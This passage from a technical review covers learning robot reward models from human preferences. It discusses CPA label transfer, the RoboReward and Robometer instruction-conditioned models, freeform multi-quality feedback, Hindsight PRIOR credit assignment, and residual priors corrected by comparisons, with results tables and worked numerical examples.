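The recordings also have to define the task, since CPA receives no other information about the goal. If half of the window clips showed an arm skilfully opening the window and half showed it skilfully closing the window, there would be no way to tell which the person wanted. Copied labels probably convey little more than whether behaviour is skilled or clumsy. This fits the accuracy figures, which shift by at most 6 percentage points when the source task changes but by up to 19 when the new task changes. If CPA were transferring detailed knowledge about buttons or taps, the source task should matter more.

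Liu and colleagues emphasise similarity between the tasks instead. In their ten pairs, accuracy fell as the tasks became less alike, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and one measure of difference. They also say that the method does worse when the gap is large, as in simulated locomotion.

They then replaced up to 20 of the 100 copied labels with true ones to test how much a few answers on the new task would help. CPA did better than the same number of true labels alone, and its advantage was largest when there were fewest true labels. On the window task, 5 to 20 true labels plus copied ones did better than 100 true labels. The true labels again came from an artificial labeller.

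A person's answers would probably be better used to check the matching than mixed in with the copied labels. With five true labels and 95 copied ones at average accuracy, about 22 of the copied labels are wrong, and the loss gives them the same weight as the true ones. In the two-by-two example, one comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$ would show which matching is right. With four clips, one comparison across the groups could show whether CPA had the groups the wrong way round, and so correct four labels at once. Liu and colleagues did not use answers to check the matching.

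### Reward models that read an instruction

A sentence such as "open the window" can specify the goal that CPA has to infer from recordings. In 2026, two research groups used such instructions to train general-purpose reward models for robot arms. Both started with a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and trained it further to judge how well a robot in a video was carrying out an instruction. Because the models take video as input, they can score robots with different bodies and sensors.

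The main obstacle was a shortage of recorded failures. Public robot recordings are mostly demonstrations by skilled operators, so a model trained on them directly could score well by rating every attempt a success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful videos by changing the instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Other language models wrote and checked the new instructions. They also created failures by cutting videos short while keeping the original instruction.

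The resulting 45,072 training examples each had a score from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a perfect result. Some of the scores came from people who had watched robots succeed and fail in RoboArena, an existing evaluation project. RoboReward learns to predict the score of a whole attempt. Lee and colleagues chose progress scores over success-or-failure labels after testing both in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on learned success-or-failure labels did much worse.

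Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used far more data and a different training objective. Their dataset has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. The count is somewhat generous, because it includes different camera views and subtasks of the same long recording. About 140,000 come from collections that mix good and bad attempts. Robometer minimises the sum of three losses:

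$$L = L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}} + L_{\text{pref}}.$$

The progress loss $L_{\text{prog}}$ trains the model to estimate how much of the task is complete at each frame. For a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames counts as half done. The success loss $L_{\text{succ}}$ trains the model to recognise when the task is complete. Neither loss is much use for a failed attempt, because nobody has labelled how much of the task the robot had completed when it failed.

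The preference loss $L_{\text{pref}}$ gets around this by asking only which of two videos does better. Most of its labels cost no human effort, because a program builds the pairs in three ways:

1. It pairs a good attempt with a worse one at the same task.
2. It pairs videos of two different tasks and prefers the one that fits the instruction.
3. It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot undoes its work, and prefers the original.

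The model processes both videos together to predict which one is preferred, whereas the Bradley-Terry model computes a separate return for each clip and compares the returns. When a robot is learning, however, its reward is the progress estimate for a single video. The comparisons improve that estimate only indirectly, through the weights that the three predictions share.

### Accuracy on unseen tasks and scenes

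Lee and colleagues kept the test instructions separate from those used in training, and people checked all 2,831 test examples. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.67 points on the five-point scale. That was the lowest error among 22 models, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The same network without the extra training was off by 0.89. Leaving out the made-up failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.85 to 1.45. Performance was uneven, with an error of 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. The test set also came from the same collections as the training data, so its robots and rooms had often appeared in training.

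Liang and colleagues used a harder test, with new recordings of six robot setups at three universities. They measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64. If there were no ties, that would mean it put 82% of pairs in the right order. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

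More data explains only part of the lead, since Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data alone. Training on progress without comparisons gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. When Robometer compared two videos directly, it chose the right one in 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality and in 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks. It is therefore better at recognising which task a robot is doing than at judging how well the robot does it.

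### Teaching real robots

Both groups used their models to improve arms that already had some skill. They started with policies pretrained on many demonstrations and applied a reinforcement learning method that steers such a policy by choosing the random input from which it generates movements. Lee and colleagues also gave the same robot rewards from a person, who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

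| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is the most direct evidence here of what human answers can still add. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person judged at least 85 attempts. The robot then succeeded in five more trials out of 20 with the monkey and two more with the drawer. Twenty trials per task are too few to measure the gain precisely, and judging one attempt is different from comparing two. Still, the person's effort was similar to that in few-shot preference learning, and the robot did noticeably better than with a reward model that needed no answers.

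Liang and colleagues had a different arm take a bowl out of a dish rack in a cluttered scene. Success rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes with Robometer's rewards, and to 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, putting a toy corn cob into a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the robot moved the wrong object. Its reports of success were right 6 times and wrong 45 times, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. A false report is especially harmful because it ends the attempt and rewards the robot for the mistake. The trials didn't include human rewards, so they can't show how much a person would have improved on Robometer.

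Learning is much easier for a robot that starts with a capable policy than it was for Hejna and Sadigh's robot, which had to learn each movement from scratch. Liang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch, in simulation, to close a drawer and a microwave. With rewards from a version of Robometer trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, these policies needed only a quarter to a half as much practice as with a reward for success alone.

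### Scale or training for adaptation

The main approaches so far use very different information to identify the new task:

| Method | Earlier data | What identifies the new task | Answers on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | 1.5 million artificial comparisons | Comparisons | 200 to 2,500 for arm tasks |
| CPA | 6 comparisons | Recordings of attempts at the task | None, or up to 20 |
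| RoboReward | 45,072 scored videos | An instruction | None |
| Robometer | About 1.06 million recordings | An instruction | None |

Hejna and Sadigh's MAML pretraining prepares the weights for adaptation, while RoboReward and Robometer are trained to minimise the average loss over all their data. In the earlier two-task example, minimising the average loss produced a single set of weights that was a compromise between closing the window and holding the handle. Instructions remove that conflict, because a network that receives "close the window" or "hold the handle" as input can learn a suitable reward for each, and doesn't need to adapt when the instruction changes.

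The best argument for scale is that the reward model can handle a new task without new comparisons. A person can type an instruction in seconds, and the robot doesn't have to produce clips worth comparing before it gets a useful reward. In the window example from the first section, the instruction "close the window" should be enough to rule out a reward for idle gripping. Training also doesn't require hand-written rewards and scripted policies for every earlier task, because successful demonstrations and automatically built pairs provide the labels.

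Plain training can also produce a good starting point for further learning. Liang and colleagues continued training Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of 10,722 robot successes and failures, and Robometer's ranking score $\tau$ rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The original vision-language model reached only 0.10 with the same additional training. Adjusting only a small set of added weights gave Robometer a score of 0.79, almost as high as adjusting the whole network. Average-loss pretraining helped a great deal here, but it did worse than no pretraining in the navigation experiments of Xu, Ratner and colleagues.

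But RoboFAC is a large dataset, and even the less compute-intensive version of this training used 500 steps of 8 examples, or 4,000 examples. Neither paper reports how performance changes with the number of examples of a new task, say 10, 50 or 200. A few dozen answers might be enough for a model that already ranks most attempts correctly, or they might barely change a network with 4 billion parameters.

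The case for MAML is strongest when the goal is hard to describe in an instruction, such as a particular spot on an unmarked table. A person's new answers can also correct a wrong prior, whereas RoboReward and Robometer, used without further training, cannot adjust to a person's disagreement. They also have trouble with vague instructions. Robometer's progress estimate tended to stall when the instruction was only to make coffee, but rose steadily when the instruction described the steps in detail.

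Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 17 Meta-World tasks but did not compare it with a meta-learned reward model. Its reward rose fairly steadily over successful videos, with an average correlation of 0.93 between reward and time. This is a much easier test than training a policy, and it doesn't show how Robometer would do on Hejna and Sadigh's six tasks.

### What the instruction leaves out

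Even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't capture everything people want from a robot. In two demonstrations of setting a table, the robot may put the plate in the right place, but lower it gently in one and drop it from a height in the other. Robometer's progress target ends at 1 for both. Most of its comparisons train it to prefer success to failure, the requested task to another task, or progress to its reversal, and none of these trains it to prefer a careful success to a careless one.

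The model also largely can't measure speed, because Liang and colleagues reduce every training video to the same number of frames to stop it from using length as a shortcut for judging quality. In the trials with real robots, they added a penalty for every time step by hand. The model can't measure force either, since video doesn't show how hard a gripper squeezes until something slips or breaks.

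Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of judgements that are missing in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. People watched two attempts, named the qualities that mattered to them, such as speed, care or hygiene, and said which attempt was better on each. The researchers then trained a single reward model on all of these answers, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to whole attempts. The model's reward also depends on the name of the quality.

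Some hard comparisons become easy when the question names the quality to compare. In a task where the arm had to serve toast with a spatula, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People struggled to say which of two such attempts was better overall, but could easily say which was cleaner and which got the toast onto the plate.

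On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The alternatives included learning from success alone and learning from one overall preference. Robots rewarded only for success learned to put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates. The advantage was smaller in one of the simulated tasks, rearranging objects. There, the method succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 79% for overall preferences with the same number of answers. This difference is well within the uncertainty.

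Torne and colleagues did not test their method against RoboReward or Robometer. Their method is also not few-shot, since the toast task alone took 295 pairs of attempts and about 1,477 answers, five per pair. But the reward model had to learn everything from those answers, including what counts as progress. People gave mostly coarse feedback at first, such as whether a robot had folded a pair of shorts at all, and turned to wrinkles and alignment once it could fold them reliably. A general reward model could plausibly replace much of the early feedback, so that people would only need to answer the questions about wrinkles.

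## Hindsight priors and the credit given to each moment

A hindsight prior affects only how the value of a segment is spread over its moments. Unlike meta-learned weights, task embeddings and instructions, it doesn't help a program work out which task a person wants, so it would treat a clip of a moving window the same way whether the person wanted the window open or shut. The program learns the prior from the robot's own experience on the target task, with no earlier tasks, and computes it for each segment after the segment ends.

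Preference answers constrain only a segment's total reward, and when there are few of them, a reward model tends to spread that total too evenly across the segment. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards an ordinary reward model learned for closing a box and found them almost flat within each segment. In a task where the arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of the learned ones were around 0.4 to 0.5. The robot can learn little from flat rewards about which of its actions made a segment better.

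### Soft constraints on the reward's shape

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) proposes a framework called PRIOR ("PRIor Over Rewards"). It adds soft constraints to the comparison loss, which penalize some reward functions without ruling them out.

One constraint comes from a transformer that predicts the last state of a segment from the earlier ones. A transformer forms its prediction from a weighted mix of its inputs, and these attention weights $w$ add up to 1. The program applies a softmax to the segment's rewards, which turns them into positive shares that also add up to 1, and penalises the reward model when the shares differ from the weights:

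$$L_r = D_{\text{KL}}\big(w \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\hat r)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares match.

The other constraint uses a classifier that takes both segments of a pair and predicts the person's answer. The program measures how strongly each state affects that prediction and pushes the rewards to follow the same pattern. This is meant for pairs where one segment wins only because something bad happens in the other, so the winner's states deserve no special credit.

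Verma and Metcalf computed both constraints on symbols such as "at the top edge", because they expect people to reason in such terms. They tested the framework on an 8-by-8 grid, where an agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The target reward was negative everywhere and lowest far from the goal. PRIOR recovered this pattern from 40 artificial comparisons of 8-step segments, while PEBBLE needed more than 96. Neither method recovered it with segments of 3 or 5 steps.

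Part of this saving is hard to attribute to the constraints. PEBBLE had already learned lower rewards for squares further from the goal, but its rewards were all positive. Adding the same number to every reward changes neither a softmax nor the comparison loss for segments of equal length, so PRIOR's losses don't directly favour negative rewards. In a fairer test, where both methods' rewards were forced to be negative, both produced the best policy, and PRIOR's reward was still closer to the target (a distance of 0.54, against 0.82 for PEBBLE).

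### Redistributing a predicted return

For robot tasks, Verma and Metcalf developed Hindsight PRIOR (2024), which drops the symbols and the classifier but still takes its weights from a network that predicts the future. It works as follows:

1. A transformer learns to predict the robot's next state from the states and actions so far. It trains on the experience that SAC already stores, so the robot needs no extra practice.
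2. The program feeds each compared segment into the transformer and records how much attention the final prediction gives to each moment's state and action. Averaging over the network's layers gives each moment $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, its state importance.
3. The program adds up the reward model's current rewards for the segment and divides this predicted return among the moments in proportion to their weights.
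4. The reward model trains to approach these targets while also fitting the person's answers.

For a segment of $T$ moments, the added term is the mean squared distance from the targets:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2, \qquad \hat G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is again the comparison loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The technique, called return redistribution, comes from tasks in which a known reward arrives late and is spread over the steps that led to it. Here the technique spreads a predicted return instead.

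Suppose a segment has four moments and a predicted return of 8, which the reward model currently divides evenly:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 8 |

The added term is $(1.44 + 4 + 0.16 + 1.44)/4 = 1.76$, and it falls to zero if the rewards move to their targets. The total reward stays at 8, so the fit to the answers doesn't change. The answers can therefore determine a segment's total reward while the prior determines how to divide it among the moments.

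The added term can also be zero with other totals. It would be zero if the return were −8 and the rewards were −0.8, −4, −2.4 and −0.8. It would also be zero if the reward were zero at every moment, because the return and all the targets would then be zero.

A reward of zero is also the easiest solution to apply everywhere. Suppose the state and action in moment 2 appear again, with the same weight of 0.5, in a segment with a return of 2. The target there is 1 instead of 4, but the reward model can give a state and action only one number, so it can't match both targets. A reward of zero everywhere removes all such conflicts.

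This would explain why the robot learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the prior overwhelmed the answers. They conclude that the weights mark notable moments in a segment but carry no information about the task. In their main experiments, they set $\lambda$ to 1,000 on Meta-World and 5 on DeepMind Control, a benchmark of simulated walking and running, to keep the two losses on the same scale. A person teaching a new task would have to find a suitable value without knowing the true reward.

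### Results on nine simulated tasks

Verma and Metcalf built Hindsight PRIOR on top of PEBBLE and compared it with three other PEBBLE extensions: Meta-Reward-Net; SURF, which adds answers that the program predicts; and RUNE, which makes the robot explore where its reward networks disagree. An artificial labeller answered all the questions, and each method had five runs per task.

Each score is a method's performance relative to SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. Performance is measured by success rate on Meta-World and by return on DeepMind Control. A method that ends at 100% success scores lower if it gets there slowly, so a score of 0.66 doesn't mean that the trained robot succeeds 66% of the time.

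| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Opening a door | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Pressing a button | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| **Meta-World average** | **0.66** | **0.56** | **0.56** |
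| Two-legged walker, walking | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| **DeepMind Control average** | **0.59** | **0.48** | **0.55** |

The four baselines averaged between 0.53 and 0.56 on Meta-World and between 0.48 and 0.55 on DeepMind Control. Hindsight PRIOR did best on all six arm tasks, though sometimes by only a few hundredths. The evidence from locomotion is weaker. SURF did better than Hindsight PRIOR on the walker, and PEBBLE matched it on the four-legged robot, so most of Hindsight PRIOR's advantage over PEBBLE's average comes from two tasks.

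Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR reached 80% success with as little as half the feedback. Comparisons arrived on a fixed schedule, so a method that learns in fewer steps can also need fewer comparisons. On door opening, it reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the baselines. But the Meta-World budgets ranged from 400 to 10,000 comparisons, and half of even the smallest is far more than a few dozen. SURF won on one task, walker, where each session had only ten comparisons.

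Hindsight PRIOR also handled wrong labels better than PEBBLE. Verma and Metcalf flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels on a window-opening task, and Hindsight PRIOR did better at every level. With 20% of its labels wrong, it outperformed PEBBLE with none wrong. This is probably because the weights come from the robot's movements alone. A wrong label can distort a segment's total, but it can't directly change how the program divides that total. The test covered only one task, and its random errors are simpler than the mistakes people make.

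### Where the gain comes from

Any redistribution smooths the learned reward, which might help regardless of the weights. To test this, Verma and Metcalf gave every moment the same weight, so all four targets in the example would be 2. Equal weighting did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, but clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR.

Another possibility is that the gain comes from teaching the reward model how the environment behaves. The researchers replaced the redistribution term with a bisimulation loss, which trains the reward model to represent two states as similar if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states. This improved marginally on PEBBLE. Knowledge of the dynamics therefore seems to explain some of the gain, but most of it depends on the weights.

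The weights may not have to single out a few decisive moments. Verma and Metcalf tried to sharpen them by rescaling them from 0 to 1 and applying a softmax, and performance hardly changed. But this procedure can also flatten the weights. In the example, it turns 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.16, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.16. In a 50-step segment like those in the experiments, it gives any one moment at most about 5% of the return, compared with 2% under equal weights. If such mild differences work as well as the original weights, the benefit may come from giving some moments slightly more weight rather than from finding the one that decided the answer.

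### Do people judge by moments that predict the future?

People pay more attention to some moments than others when they evaluate behaviour. Verma and Metcalf justify the weights by assuming that people focus on the moments that best summarise a clip, and that these are the moments most useful for predicting what comes next.

Verma and Metcalf's direct evidence is a few examples. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the transformer attended to the point where the character jumped from a platform toward a rope. They also found that important moments overlapped with the task in Meta-World. No person judged any clips in these experiments, and Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may consider different moments important.

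Another difficulty is that an ideal predictor could, in theory, put all its attention on the last moment of the segment, because the next state in a Markov decision process depends only on the present state and action. The targets in the example would then be 0, 0, 0 and 8. Verma and Metcalf found that their transformer does attend to earlier moments, even when prediction doesn't require it. This helps the method, but it means the weights partly reflect how the network happened to learn.

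A brief collision is a harder case. Suppose two clips of an arm closing a window differ only at moment 2, when the arm in one clip bumps a vase, which wobbles and settles. The person prefers the clip without the bump. Nothing later depends on the wobble, so suppose moment 2 gets a weight of only 0.05 in both clips.

To predict this choice with 98% confidence, the reward model needs a gap of 4 between the returns, say 4 for the clean clip and 0 for the other. The clips differ only at moment 2, so the whole gap has to come from there. But the prior's targets for that moment are 0.2 and 0, a gap of only 0.2. The prior therefore pulls the gap below 4, and the reward model will probably learn too small a penalty for the bump. When clips differ throughout, the model can also fit the prior by attributing the lower return to the way the arm approached the handle.

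If the vase instead fell into the window's track and blocked it, the final state would depend heavily on the collision. The transformer would then probably attend to the collision, and the prior would help. The method is therefore better suited to accidents that affect the final state than to near misses.

People do care about collisions. For *FARPLS*, a study of how people label robot clips, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 participants after each had compared 36 pairs of clips of an arm moving a can. All of them put either safety, which included collisions, or efficiency first. One participant thought at first that it was essential not to knock the can over, because the robot probably couldn't pick it up again. After seeing the robot do so, he changed how much the collision mattered to him. This fits the premise well, since he judged the collision by what followed. Another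 participant didn't notice a minor collision between the can and the table, and a moment that nobody notices should get no credit or blame for the answer. Efficiency can't be credited to any single moment, because it depends on the length of the whole path or the time it takes.

Experiments with human preferences also give the premise partial support. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices fit a model based on regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, better than one based on summed rewards. The change in state value from the start to the end of a segment also helped explain the choices, so people seem to consider where behaviour leads. But whether a new state is more valuable depends on the goal, and a transformer that only predicts movement has no information about the goal.

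### Other ways to assign credit

Later work supports the aim of Hindsight PRIOR more than its squared-error term. Gao and colleagues took their weights from one expert demonstration. A moment gets more weight the closer its state and action are to some moment in the demonstration. They then used the same kind of weights in two ways. One was the redistribution from Hindsight PRIOR. The other, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), puts a weighted sum of rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adds no further loss. These are the success rates on three Meta-World tasks, learned from stored recordings:

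| Task and number of comparisons | No weights | Redistribution | Weighted sum (SPW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping, 100 | 40.4% | 39.2% | 50.0% |
| Sweeping, 200 | 23.2% | 36.8% | 74.8% |
| Pulling a handle, 100 | 30.0% | 31.2% | 50.4% |
| Pulling a handle, 200 | 27.4% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Turning a dial, 100 | 34.0% | 34.4% | 46.4% |
| Turning a dial, 200 | 44.0% | 38.4% | 48.4% |

Redistribution did little better than using no weights. Gao and colleagues think its squared-error term conflicts with the comparison loss, as it does in the examples above when one state has two targets. A weighted sum avoids this because it sets no targets for the rewards. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, an answer pushes the reward of the heavier moment five times as hard. The experiment doesn't test Hindsight PRIOR as a whole, because the weights came from a demonstration and the robot couldn't practise.

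With 200 human answers per task, SPW also outperformed the Preference Transformer, closing a box in 56.4% of attempts compared with 19.2%, and sweeping an object into a hole in 70.0% compared with 39.2%. It would still struggle with the vase. An expert demonstration is unlikely to include a collision, so the bump would not resemble anything in it and would probably get a low weight.

A reward model can instead learn the weights from the answers. *Preference Transformer* (2023) does this, and its attention appeared to pick out the events that decided people's choices. In principle, it could learn that one bump outweighs everything else in a clip. It probably needs more answers to do so, since it never succeeded at one of the sweeping tasks and almost never closed the box in SPW's tests with 100 and 200 artificial comparisons. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole runs to learn which time step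 broke a rule. In one test, a human annotator marked any run in which a simulated cheetah fell, and *TraCeS* kept the cheetah upright more often than two other methods did.

Assigning credit in hindsight can also reward lucky choices. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gamble that pays off 10% of the time and a safe choice that is better on average. In the paper's four example comparisons, the gamble appears five times and pays off three times, so an ordinary reward model learns to favour it. Weights based on importance wouldn't solve this, because a gamble may well be the moment that best predicts the rest of the clip. The paper's method learns a separate reward for each possible outcome, then averages these rewards, weighting each by how often its outcome follows in a large set of unlabelled recordings,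 so the gamble's 90% failure rate counts against it.

PAWS, a method by Taranovic and colleagues, scores whole segments instead of dividing credit among their moments, and trains the policy to imitate every action in a segment according to that segment's score. On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 artificial comparisons, PAWS succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 63% to 67% for versions that scored single moments. With 50 comparisons, PAWS reached 51% to 52% and the single-moment versions 40% to 44%. Imitating all the recordings without using any comparisons reached 46%, which suggests that when comparisons are this scarce, assigning credit badly can be worse than not assigning it at all.

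PAWS had similar success with people. Ten participants gave 50 answers each on two tasks, and the better version of PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 74% for plain imitation. But its recordings came from four policies of different skill, so most segments were probably good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect PAWS to do less well when a segment mixes good and bad behavior. In the vase example, it would discourage both bumping the vase and closing the window.

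People could settle such cases by giving a little more information. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they attach a reason to each preference, and the reward model learns to predict both the reasons and the rewards. The reason "collision" would identify what was wrong with the clip, but the program would still have to work out when the collision happened.

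An interruption shows when a person objected to what the robot was doing. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections by 120 people who stopped a robot and redirected it. They turned the moments before each interruption into comparisons, assuming either that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse or that it had improved to a peak and then declined. These comparisons predicted well when people would step in, but comparing the corrected path with the robot's original plan was better for inferring the goal. Combining the two worked well even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. If someone stops the arm just after it hits the vase, assuming a peak is safer, because assuming a steady decline would also penalise the moments before the collision, when the arm was doing nothing wrong.

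## A prior reward corrected by comparisons

Someone who can't write a perfect reward for closing a window can often write a rough one, such as one that rewards staying close to the handle. Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward and use comparisons to learn what is wrong with it. Unlike a hindsight prior, a rough reward contains information about the target task, so the robot has a goal to practise before anyone compares its behaviours.

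Their residual reward model is a sum of two terms:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + g\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The prior reward $r^0$ stays fixed. The correction $g$ is a neural network trained on comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss. It takes the prior's value as one of its inputs. The rest of the loop follows PEBBLE but omits the initial exploration.

The prior can come from several sources. One is a hand-written reward that penalises the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. Another is a reward function that GPT-5 wrote from the simulator's source code and a description of the task. The researchers kept the best of five candidates and did not revise it after training began.

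The third source of the prior is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward by training a network to distinguish expert behaviour from the robot's. Learning this prior took 50 demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward, then a million steps of practice on the target task. By the end of that practice, AIRL's own policy succeeded every time.

### From Bayes' rule to a bounded correction

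The sum follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a reward function $r$ given the answers $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\, p(r).$$

The Bradley-Terry model supplies $p(\mathcal{D} \mid r)$. For $p(r)$, suppose that each reward follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the prior's value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Taking logarithms and writing $r = r^0 + g$, the most probable reward function is the one that minimises

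$$L_{\text{CE}}(r^0 + g) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum g^2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the comparison loss added up over the answers. A small $\sigma$ expresses confidence in the prior and makes corrections costly.

In practice, Cao and colleagues leave out the penalty and pass the network's output through a tanh function, which keeps every correction between −1 and 1. This bound can allow much larger corrections than the penalty does. In the window example from the first section, suppose the prior is the contact reward, which favours idle gripping over pushing the window closed by its frame. Under this prior, the predicted chance that the person chooses the clip in which the window closes is only 8%. If the person does choose that clip and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the best correction with the penalty changes each of the 25 rewards in either clip by only about 0.009, and the predicted chance rises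 to 11%. With the bound alone, the network could change each reward by almost 1, enough to reverse the prediction completely after one answer.

The penalty allows a correction of any size if enough answers support it, while the bound allows small corrections freely but none larger than 1. Under the bound, the difference between two rewards can therefore change by at most 2. For this reason, Cao and colleagues divide the prior by its standard deviation over the robot's experience whenever that exceeds 1. A rare, large reward can still remain too large for the correction to cancel. If a prior gives a reward of 5 for an event in 1% of time steps and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is only about 0.5, so the prior isn't scaled down. Scaling would start only once the robot had begun to exploit the mistake. None of the priors in the experiments was large enough to need scaling.

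### Adding a correction or fine-tuning the weights

On Cao and colleagues' button-pressing task, the residual model reached 100% success, while fine-tuning the prior's weights on comparisons stalled at about 20%. Both methods used the same imitation reward as the prior.

They trace the failure to the change of loss. AIRL's network first learned from demonstrations through a squared-error loss. When training switched to comparisons, its gradient dropped almost to zero, so the weights stopped changing. A separate correction network avoids this switch. But the evidence covers only one kind of pretrained reward, and the network might have ended its first training in a state where its weights would be hard to change with any new loss.

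Fine-tuning often works when the pretraining suits the later training. Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learned weights, which had been trained on comparisons from the start, adapted well. *Grana* (2026), a robot reward model that takes instructions as input, reuses its whole pretrained network when training on a new, longer task. Pretraining on shorter tasks reduced its error by 15.8% to 28.3% compared with starting from the underlying vision-language model.

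Fine-tuning on few answers can damage a good reward, even with the same loss throughout. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) taught robots that could already do a task to do it in a certain style, such as closing a drawer from the right. Fine-tuning the full reward model made it give high rewards only in the narrow region that the new answers covered, and the robot could lose the ability to close the drawer at all.

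FLoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small correction inside each layer instead of at the output. The correction to a layer's weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, it has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. It starts at zero, so the reward model initially behaves exactly as before. These are some of the returns for the original task and the new style, where higher is better:

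| Task and number of answers | Original task, FLoRA | Original task, fine-tuning | Style, FLoRA | Style, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button, 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Closing a drawer, 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Closing a drawer, 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −4 | −11 |
| Cheetah, 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |

FLoRA kept more of the original skill than fine-tuning did in every row. With the fewest answers, however, it learned less of the new style on the drawer and cheetah tasks. Freezing a prior also preserves the parts that the person wants to change.

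### What a rough prior adds

In the original 2025 results, Cao and colleagues compared several priors on five Meta-World tasks. These success rates are averages over the whole of training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final policy:

| Reward model | All five tasks | Sweeping an object into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 64% | 28% |
| Prior: object close to goal | 70% | 32% |
| Prior: gripper close to object | 76% | 49% |
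| Prior: both distances | 78% | 49% |
| Prior: imitation | 71% | 41% |

Rewarding the gripper for getting closer to the object helped more than rewarding the object for getting closer to its goal, even though only the second reward describes the purpose of the task. Cao and colleagues conclude that a prior should reward the first stage, which is reaching the object. An arm that reaches the object soon starts to move it, and the comparisons can then focus on what the arm does with it. Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained model helped in a similar way by drawing the arm toward the window.

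Much of the reward still had to come from the comparisons. Policies trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time at unlocking a door and pressing a button, while those trained on the full model reached 100%. In versions of two tasks where the robot saw only camera images and its own position, the hand-written and language-model priors were almost useless alone because they couldn't depend on the object's current position, but the robot learned both tasks when a correction was added.

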